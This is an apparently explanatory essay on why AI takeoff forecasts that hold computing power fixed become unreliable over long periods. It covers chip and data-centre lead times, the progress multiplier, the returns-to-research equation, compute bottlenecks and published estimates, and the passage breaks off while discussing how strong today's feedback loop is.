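# Fixed-compute assumptions in AI takeoff forecasts and why they fail over long periods

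## What is a takeoff forecast, and what does "fixed compute" mean?

A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to go from automating a large part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, made one for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to 2030. They assumed that AI able to do all the coding in AI research would exist by March 2027. Their median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, was April 2028, about a year later, but their 80% range ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. All of these dates assumed "no increases in training compute", where compute means computing power.

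The simulations behind that upper end leave AI companies with the same chips for more than seventy years. Real companies would keep buying chips, and the extra compute would bring superintelligence sooner, so the upper end shouldn't be read as a calendar date. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed growth in compute among the things they did not have time to model.

### Timelines and takeoff

Forecasters usually divide the time until superintelligence into two periods. A timelines forecast covers the period from today until AI takes over much of AI research, and a takeoff forecast covers the period from then until superintelligence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a timelines forecast by estimating when AI will be able to replace a company's coders. Lifland gave a takeoff forecast in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, where his median for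 getting from that point to superintelligence was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten.

A takeoff forecast therefore gives a duration. Kokotajlo and Lifland turned their durations into dates by adding them to an assumed start in March 2027, so a later start would make the dates later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since clarified that its forecasts describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

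The two periods can also rest on different assumptions about compute, even within one project. Lifland told AXRP that compute in AI 2027 kept growing in the years before AI automated coding, though slightly more slowly than it had earlier. In the takeoff model, it stopped growing.

### Compute and software

AI progress has two sources, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains. One is more compute. Developers can spend more on chips, or hardware researchers can design chips that do more for the same price. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, and scaling alone took the model from babble to coherent conversation and working code.

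The other source is software progress, which here means every gain in AI that does not come from more compute. It includes improvements to the neural network's structure, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, and the "scaffolding" that lets a finished model use tools or work with other models. Some of this progress is easy to measure. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research group Epoch estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Other software gains, such as turning a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, are hard to measure.

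Forecasters combine the two sources into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Suppose a company has three times as many chips as last year, and its new methods need only a quarter as much compute to train an equally capable model. Its software is then four times as efficient, and its effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12, slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). With last year's methods, it would have needed twelve times last year's chips to do as well. If the company had added no chips, its effective compute would still have grown fourfold. A fixed-compute takeoff forecast holds physical compute constant and estimates how far and how fast software alone can raise effective compute.

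Multiplying the two factors is a simplification. The phrase "a model of a given ability" requires some way to measure ability, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, adding that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The two factors also interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a network design improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A company that never gets more chips would miss some of the gains such designs bring at larger scale. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for rapid progress from software alone, but probably not by much, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their algorithmic progress.

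### What the chips do

AI companies use compute for training, experiments and inference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test an idea before they try it in a full training run. Inference means running finished models, either for customers or for the company's own research.

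These uses compete for the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at an AI company in which one big training run takes most of the compute and the research teams divide up the rest, each doing about one small run a week. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by moving chips to other work. It sketches a company that devotes 66% of its compute to making AI more capable. The proposal would cut that share to 20% and devote 51% to serving customers. When the number of chips is constant, one use can take more of them only if another takes less. Better software loosens this constraint by letting the same chips run more experiments or more copies of a model.

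Today human researchers produce most of the ideas that improve AI software. Once AI can do this research, better software will make AI researchers more capable and let more of them run on the same chips. Those researchers will then find further software improvements, creating a feedback loop. Diminishing returns slow the loop, because researchers pick the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work. If the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, progress accelerates even with a fixed amount of compute. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

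### The milestones

Takeoff forecasts measure progress through this loop by a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, much faster and in many copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher |
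| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Do AI research vastly better than the best human |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do virtually every cognitive task much better than the best humans |

AC and SC differ in how much work the AI must do. Lifland and colleagues count AC as reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. SC, the starting point of the 2025 forecast, is much harder to reach. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

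Beyond coding, a SAR mainly needs research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. In the 2025 forecast, a SAR also had to be 30 times faster than the best human researcher and 30 times more numerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, drops both requirements, so "SAR" refers to an easier milestone in later work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

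A SIAR counts as "vastly better" than the best researcher at a leading AI company if its lead over that researcher is twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one, measured on a multiplicative scale. So if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, a SIAR's is worth 3 × 3 = 9 times the best researcher's. ASI is defined similarly, but the definition covers every cognitive task and compares the AI with whole professions instead of one company's staff. Recent forecasts often stop short of ASI, at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

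### The progress multiplier

To estimate the time between milestones, forecasters need to know how much the AI at each milestone speeds up research. The AI R&D progress multiplier, which the AI Futures Project now calls "AI software R&D uplift", is how many times faster software progress is with AI's help than with human researchers alone. If a company with AI makes as much software progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Forecasters also estimate human-only time, which is how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with fixed compute and no AI help. In Lifland's example on AXRP, a step that would take people three years takes three-fifths of a year at a multiplier of 5.

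This multiplier differs from a gain in staff productivity, though the two are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would speed up the writing of code about 100-fold but software progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and work out what to try next. Scarce compute causes part of that delay. This limit on research speed is called a compute bottleneck, and adding more researchers, human or AI, cannot remove it.

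The multiplier applies only to software progress, while AI progress as a whole also depends on compute. Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from software and half from compute. With a multiplier of 5 and compute growing as before, overall progress is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 times as fast. With no growth in compute, it is 5 / 2 = 2.5 times as fast. Published estimates do not always refer to the same quantity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

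A multiplier of 2 means that AI doubles the speed of software progress compared with human researchers who face the same remaining problems. It does not mean that software will improve at twice today's rate from then on, because the problems get harder. The AI 2027 team made this mistake in their timelines model. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI with a multiplier of a million at a time when algorithms have almost reached their limits. It would transform research if brought back to the present, but would make very little progress in its own time.

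### Three meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed compute" could mean at least three things. It could mean that the stock of compute is constant, so a company that starts takeoff with a million chips still has the equivalent of a million chips ten years later. It could also mean that compute grows at a constant rate. If it doubles every year, the same company has the equivalent of about a billion chips after ten years. The statement "compute does not accelerate in this model" is true in both cases, even though the company ends up with about a thousand times more compute in the second.

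A third possibility is a cap on only the largest training run. The company can buy as many chips as it likes, but no single model can take more than a set amount of compute to train. It could use the new chips for experiments and for more copies of its AI researchers, which would make its software improve faster. A constant stock of chips does not impose this cap, because the same chips do twice as much calculation if they run for twice as long. The company could train a larger model on the chips it already has by training for longer.

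The 2025 forecast restricts more than its headline condition, "no increases in training compute", suggests. When Kokotajlo and Lifland define human-only time, they fix the researchers' supply of hardware, hold the number of researchers constant, and rule out any system that takes more training compute than the superhuman coder did. In a footnote, they also hold the compute for experiments at its starting level. On AXRP, Lifland summarized this as the companies "just using the chips better".

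Proposals to slow AI down involve other kinds of limits. Dean and Larsen would restrict the share of compute used to make AI more capable, but total compute could still grow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which Kaplan explains as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. A company could reach such a limit by improving its software, without adding chips.

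From here on, "fixed compute" means a constant physical stock of compute for training, experiments and inference combined. Forethought uses the same assumption to define a software intelligence explosion, but cautions that hardware probably won't stay fixed once AI can do all of AI research, so an intelligence explosion may be more likely than the fixed-compute analysis implies.

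## Why do forecasters hold compute fixed?

Forecasters who hold compute fixed still expect AI companies to keep buying chips. They make the assumption because software can improve faster than new chips arrive, and because extra chips should only make takeoff faster. Holding the stock of chips constant also keeps the model simple and lets them study software on its own.

### Chips arrive slowly

Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on software because its feedback loop is stronger. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, while a better chip design takes a long time to produce at scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds chips constant in a model of AI research for a similar reason. According to a footnote, compute "is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop" on the short timescales that people worry about.

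A feedback loop that ran through hardware would be much slower. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says sceptics expect a gradual cycle lasting decades, in which each small gain in AI's ability lets it take over some more work, such as making chips, and the extra output pays for the next small gain. The loop in AI 2027 is faster because smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they already have.

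The delay in getting new chips depends on how many a company wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the following:

| What has to happen | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
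| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. The largest investments would require new factories because they would pay for tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, made only one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024.

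Figures from 2026 are similar, with some faster exceptions. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". But Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that in October TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later.

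Getting electricity to a data centre can take longer than building it. The shell takes 18–24 months to build in most US markets, but the average wait for a utility to deliver power is four years, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. In 2022 the average wait was 12–18 months. The biggest AI projects are often faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI was aiming for Colossus 2 to reach one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, within 12 months.

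These lead times are long compared with the one-year takeoff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. A company that ordered a chip factory on the day it automated coding would probably have superintelligence before the factory was finished. In a ten-year takeoff, the factory could be operating for half of that period. AI might shorten the wait by designing projects better or by operating construction robots, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative.

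However, lead times only limit how quickly the supply of compute can respond to AI progress. The supply still grows during takeoff, as chips and data centres that companies ordered beforehand arrive. By October 2026 TSMC had finished building its second factory in Arizona and was installing the equipment. It had moved mass production there forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's earnings call. If takeoff had started in March 2027, as in AI 2027, that factory would have begun mass production within months. Tadepalli's footnote is therefore a good reason to leave chips out of the feedback loop, but a weaker reason to treat the stock of compute as constant.

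A single company can also add compute faster than the world can. It can buy or rent chips within months, well inside a one-year takeoff. But when chips are scarce, it mostly gets chips that other buyers would have had. They were scarce in June 2026, when Wei said that customer demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Lead times are therefore a stronger reason to hold the world's total compute fixed than to hold the leading company's share fixed.

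### More chips should only speed things up

One reason to hold compute fixed is to avoid overestimating the speed of takeoff, since AI progress that accelerates without new chips should also accelerate with them. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a takeoff of under a year was likely on fixed hardware, and even more likely with some hardware growth. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They call constant compute "obviously a conservative assumption", since compute will probably keep growing and add to that progress.

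A fixed-compute model is conservative about speed because it gives a minimum speed, and therefore a maximum duration. If software alone would take one year to produce superintelligence, software and new chips together would take at most a year, which is enough to show that takeoff can be fast. If software alone would take seventy years, the two together might take five years or fifty, and the model only establishes that they would take at most seventy.

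Holding compute fixed makes slow takeoffs look more likely than they are. Suppose a fixed-compute model gives a 60% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 10% chance that it lasts more than thirty. Once compute can grow, the first probability should be at least 60% and the second at most 10%. Someone who thinks takeoff will be fast can therefore cite the 60% as a cautious estimate, but someone who thinks it will be slow can't use the 10% that way.

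Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to ASI, is an extreme case. Their 80% range for human-only time went up to a million years. They thought this upper end was probably too high, but said software progress could conceivably slow dramatically "with no increases in training compute". That may be true, but a company whose software had stopped improving would have a strong reason to buy more chips.

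### Separating software from spending

The amount of compute a company has depends on its investors, its power supply and the output of chip factories. Forecasters who let compute grow have to make assumptions about all of these. For example, Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, which includes decisions about how much to invest in AI, predicts that the optimal investment today is $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Holding compute fixed lets forecasters avoid these assumptions and study only whether better software makes software improve faster. Tadepalli also holds the number of human researchers constant, since otherwise progress might accelerate because of new staff instead of better AI.

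Holding compute fixed also makes the AI R&D progress multiplier easier to compare between companies and dates. AI researchers can make better use of large amounts of compute than human researchers can, so extra chips raise the multiplier even if the AI stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore compare progress with and without AI while letting compute grow by no more than about 1% in either case.

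Suppose a company's human researchers make one unit of software progress a month without AI and five units with it, so the AI multiplier is 5. The company then doubles its chips. Without AI, the researchers can't design and code enough good experiments to use all the new chips, so their progress rises only to 1.2 units a month. With AI, it rises to 9 units. The multiplier is now 9 / 1.2 = 7.5, although the AI hasn't changed. A rival with the same AI and fewer chips would have a lower multiplier, and anyone who judged the two companies' AI by their multipliers would wrongly conclude that the first company's was better.

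Changes in staff cause a similar problem. If a company lays off researchers whom AI has made obsolete, the remaining researchers would make less progress without AI, so the multiplier jumps. To avoid both distortions, Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's AI against the same baseline. They use the staff and compute that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, would have had if earlier trends had continued without research automation. They admit this makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular company, and call it the "least bad solution" they have found.

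But forecasters can share a common baseline without holding compute fixed in the forecast itself. They could measure the multiplier at a standard level of compute, then let the company's actual stock of chips grow and estimate the effect of the extra chips separately. Comparability is a good reason to define the multiplier with compute fixed, but not to leave new chips out of a forecast that runs for decades.

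Software progress is also hard to isolate in the historical data, because researchers made most of their past discoveries while compute was growing quickly, and some of those discoveries depended on that growth. Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this when they estimate the returns to software R&D (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research on fixed compute, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

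Davidson and Houlden put *r* at about 4 before correcting for compute growth. They lower it to 3 because growing compute has let researchers run more experiments of a given size each year. This correction is fairly small because the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and companies can't run many more of those than before. They then lower *r* to 1.7 because each new scale of hardware has let researchers find algorithms that only work at that scale. They base this second correction on two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, found that it doubled every 16 months.

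Together, the two corrections cut *r* by more than half. Adjusting also for software improvements getting harder to find over time brings it to 1.2, just above the threshold for acceleration. This weakens the claim that fixed-compute forecasts are conservative, because a forecast that holds compute constant but uses uncorrected data from years of rapid compute growth could overestimate how fast software would improve without more compute.

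### Keeping the model simple

Kokotajlo and Lifland also held compute fixed because they were short of time, and wrote in a footnote that they would add increases in training compute later. On AXRP, Lifland called the assumption of no new chips "basically the key simplification" in the takeoff model.

Holding compute fixed made the model much easier to build. The team could estimate the length of each step from how long humans alone would take and the multipliers at the step's start and end. Letting compute grow would also have required a forecast of the company's chip supply, a rule for dividing the chips between training, experiments and inference, and an estimate of how much each use speeds up progress. Lifland says the newer AI Futures Model is more complicated partly because it lets compute grow.

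Davidson and Houlden also held compute fixed for simplicity. Davidson had already worked on models that included hardware research and spending on compute, but this time they wanted to model software progress after full automation more carefully. They call the result a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and list the lack of compute growth among its limitations.

Leaving compute growth out of a forecast to save time is reasonable if takeoff is short, because the growth then has little effect on the answer. Suppose AI needs a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings, to get from one milestone to the next. If software efficiency doubles every month, software alone takes ten months, and doubling physical compute every year as well only reduces this to a little over nine. But if software efficiency doubles every two years, software alone takes twenty years, and the same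 growth in compute reduces this to less than seven. In reality the difference would probably be larger, because the new chips would also let researchers run more experiments.

In a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, all four reasons for holding compute fixed depend on the predicted time being short compared with the time it takes to add compute. A takeoff of a few months meets this condition, because it would end before most new orders for chips, data centres and factories could make much difference. Over a seventy-year takeoff, a company could build fourteen chip factories one after another, even if each took five years, so the condition fails.

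## Can AI progress speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips?

Progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only if better software adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Most models of a software intelligence explosion use the same equation for this, but they differ in the values they put into it and in whether they assume AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

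### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = a × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which has to rise if progress is to accelerate:

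growth rate of A = a × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time sometimes try the same ideas, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate from a given amount of research by about 16%.

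With a fixed team of human researchers, R stays constant and the growth rate falls as A rises. But the number of AI researchers depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. If research needs only labour, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is *r*, the returns to software R&D.

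The same condition follows from the definition of *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, software doubles 1.5 times during one doubling of effort and AI labour grows 2.8-fold, so the AI researchers finish the next doubling of effort sooner. If *r* is 0.7, AI labour grows only 1.6-fold and the next doubling of effort takes longer.

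Researchers also need compute for experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant and give it the same weight as labour. Doubling AI labour then raises research effort only about 1.4-fold (the square root of 2), which halves *r* to 0.5 × λ/β. Their median values for λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, so *r* is 1.2. At that value progress accelerates only slightly, with each doubling of software taking about 3% less time than the last.

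The table below shows what happens at two other values of *r* if the first doubling takes 100 days. λ is 0.6 in both columns, which differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find (β is 0.43 on the left and 0.2 on the right).

| Doubling of software | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 109 days | 93 days |
| Third | 120 days | 87 days |
| Twentieth | 544 days | 27 days |
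| All twenty together | 14.5 years | 3.1 years |

The two cases are only seven weeks apart after three doublings, but more than eleven years apart after twenty, when software is about a million times better. If *r* is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. This is one way a fixed-compute model can produce a takeoff lasting decades.

### Why the equation can't hold forever

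In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take only about four years, after which software would be infinitely good. Forecasters who use the equation expect it to describe progress for a while and then stop being accurate before software reaches that point.

One reason for a breakdown, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. An AI has to find an improvement and build it into a successor before the successor can find the next one. The paper calls the length of this cycle the generation time. The equation omits it and treats every small gain as speeding up research immediately.

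If each improvement cycle takes at least a month, a company can complete at most twelve a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. Growth can still accelerate, for example from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after. It would reach infinity only if the cycles shrank towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, where AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

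Forethought thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Improving the scaffolding around a model may take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and the quick changes probably run out if nothing else about the model improves. More plausibly, progress accelerates while AI shortens the cycle, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate once the cycle can't get any shorter. If AI made everything happen ten times faster, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

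Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which companies have to retrain their AI from scratch and use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. Their results hardly changed. But this version lets training runs keep getting shorter as progress speeds up, so it doesn't test what happens if the runs reach a minimum length.

Software may also approach a ceiling, since no algorithm could get expert performance out of a pocket calculator. Or AI may speed up only part of the work, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end for this reason. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double.

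### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The result depends mainly on three numbers:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves once this AI is in use | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
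| Room for improvement before software reaches its ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from surveys of AI researchers and partly from the equation, which gives a factor of 15. The median was lowered to 8 because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Estimating the ceiling involves more guesswork. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. If training the AI takes 10²⁸, people learn about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more efficiently, though Davidson and Houlden allow for two to six. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways AI could learn better than people, such as studying only relevant, well-prepared material.

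In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. It starts at the median of 1.2 and drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, so progress accelerates over roughly the first two of eleven orders of magnitude and slows over the other nine. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the pattern could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high almost until the ceiling, or they might collapse early because further progress requires huge experiments that a company with fixed compute can't run.

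Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with randomly drawn values for these parameters. Their 60% estimate is the share of runs in which three years of AI progress happened within one year. In about 40% of runs, three years of progress took four months or less, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress happened within one year. These are years of overall progress at the recent rate. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, software alone has to advance by six years to produce three years of overall progress.

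The three-year result depends more on the initial speed-up than on acceleration. If software improves eight times faster while compute stays fixed, AI already gains four years of progress per year, and *r* only has to be high enough to keep that pace from dropping much. Ten years of progress in one year usually requires progress to accelerate and software to start far from its limits. Someone who thinks *r* is slightly below 1 could therefore accept most of the 60% for the three-year result and still reject most of the 20% for the ten-year result.

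### Can AI researchers make up for scarce experiments?

Davidson and Houlden give labour and experiment compute equal weight, so they assume that plentiful AI labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments. Their model sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to exactly 1. Inputs with a lower elasticity are complements, and those with a higher one are substitutes. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

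The elasticity matters a great deal when only one input grows. The table shows how much research effort rises if AI labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed, with both inputs starting at equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times more AI labour | A million times more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times more research effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

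In the first row, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort, because compute is the bottleneck. Once research effort stops growing, progress slows because improvements keep getting harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that if the elasticity is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering and an explosion requires λ/β > 1, as if research needed only labour. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too. With Davidson and Houlden's median λ and β, *r* would be 2.4 if the elasticity were above 1, but there would be no explosion if it were below 1.

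There are plausible arguments on both sides. Automated researchers could save compute by generating better ideas, designing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. But ideas eventually have to be tested at a scale close to that of a leading model, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those tests can be run.

To find out which effect is stronger, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, with estimates of its staff, wages, compute and compute prices. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and labour are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies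 used about 2.6% more of it per employee.

They then tried another version, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the training run of a leading model. The relevant price is then the cost of a whole experiment, not of a single operation. If the price of computation halves while leading training runs become four times larger, an experiment at the leading scale costs twice as much. In the data, the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't replace the experiments with more labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

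A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't escape the second kind of bottleneck by improving its algorithms. More efficient algorithms would make both its experiments and its best models more powerful, so it could run no more experiments at the leading scale than before. Its AI researchers might ease the bottleneck by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests. If tests a thousandth of the size were informative enough, the company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but AI with good research taste might improve it.

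The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu's method uses only changes over time, so any constant ratio would give the same results. But if the ratio shifted as the companies grew, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. They don't choose between the two, and neither is close to the value of 1 that Davidson and Houlden use.

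### More researchers or better ones?

The equation also treats AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers are as good as a brilliant one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than he does.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for its own tasks, but the humans doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, and its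 progress slows down just as a fixed human team's would.

He calculates a return for each kind of progress and compares it with 1, as with *r*. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). This is within the range of earlier estimates of *r* that he lists, which start at 0.83 for computer chess and include 1.89 for language models and some higher values.

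Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to humans. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute, and arrives at a return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

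Both central estimates are above 1, but both returns exceed 1 in only 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. When the simulations are ranked by this rate, an explosion happens in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

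His model omits compute for experiments, so a bottleneck of the kind Whitfill and Wu describe could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. AI that chooses research directions far better than any human would make an explosion more likely, but the model counts such AI only as more efficient at a task it could already do.

One experiment suggests that large amounts of AI labour are a poor replacement for skill, at least with the models available in mid-2026. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and compared their results with the cost of having humans do the same work. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human work diminished much more slowly.

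### How strong is the feedback loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, rather than predicting what fully automated research would do. They divide the loop into three steps: more research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. For each step, they estimate the percentage by which the output grows when the input grows by 1%. Multiplying the three numbers gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help.

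For the first link they use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second they use 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, have risen with training compute. The third is mostly unknown, so they calculate how strong it would need to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

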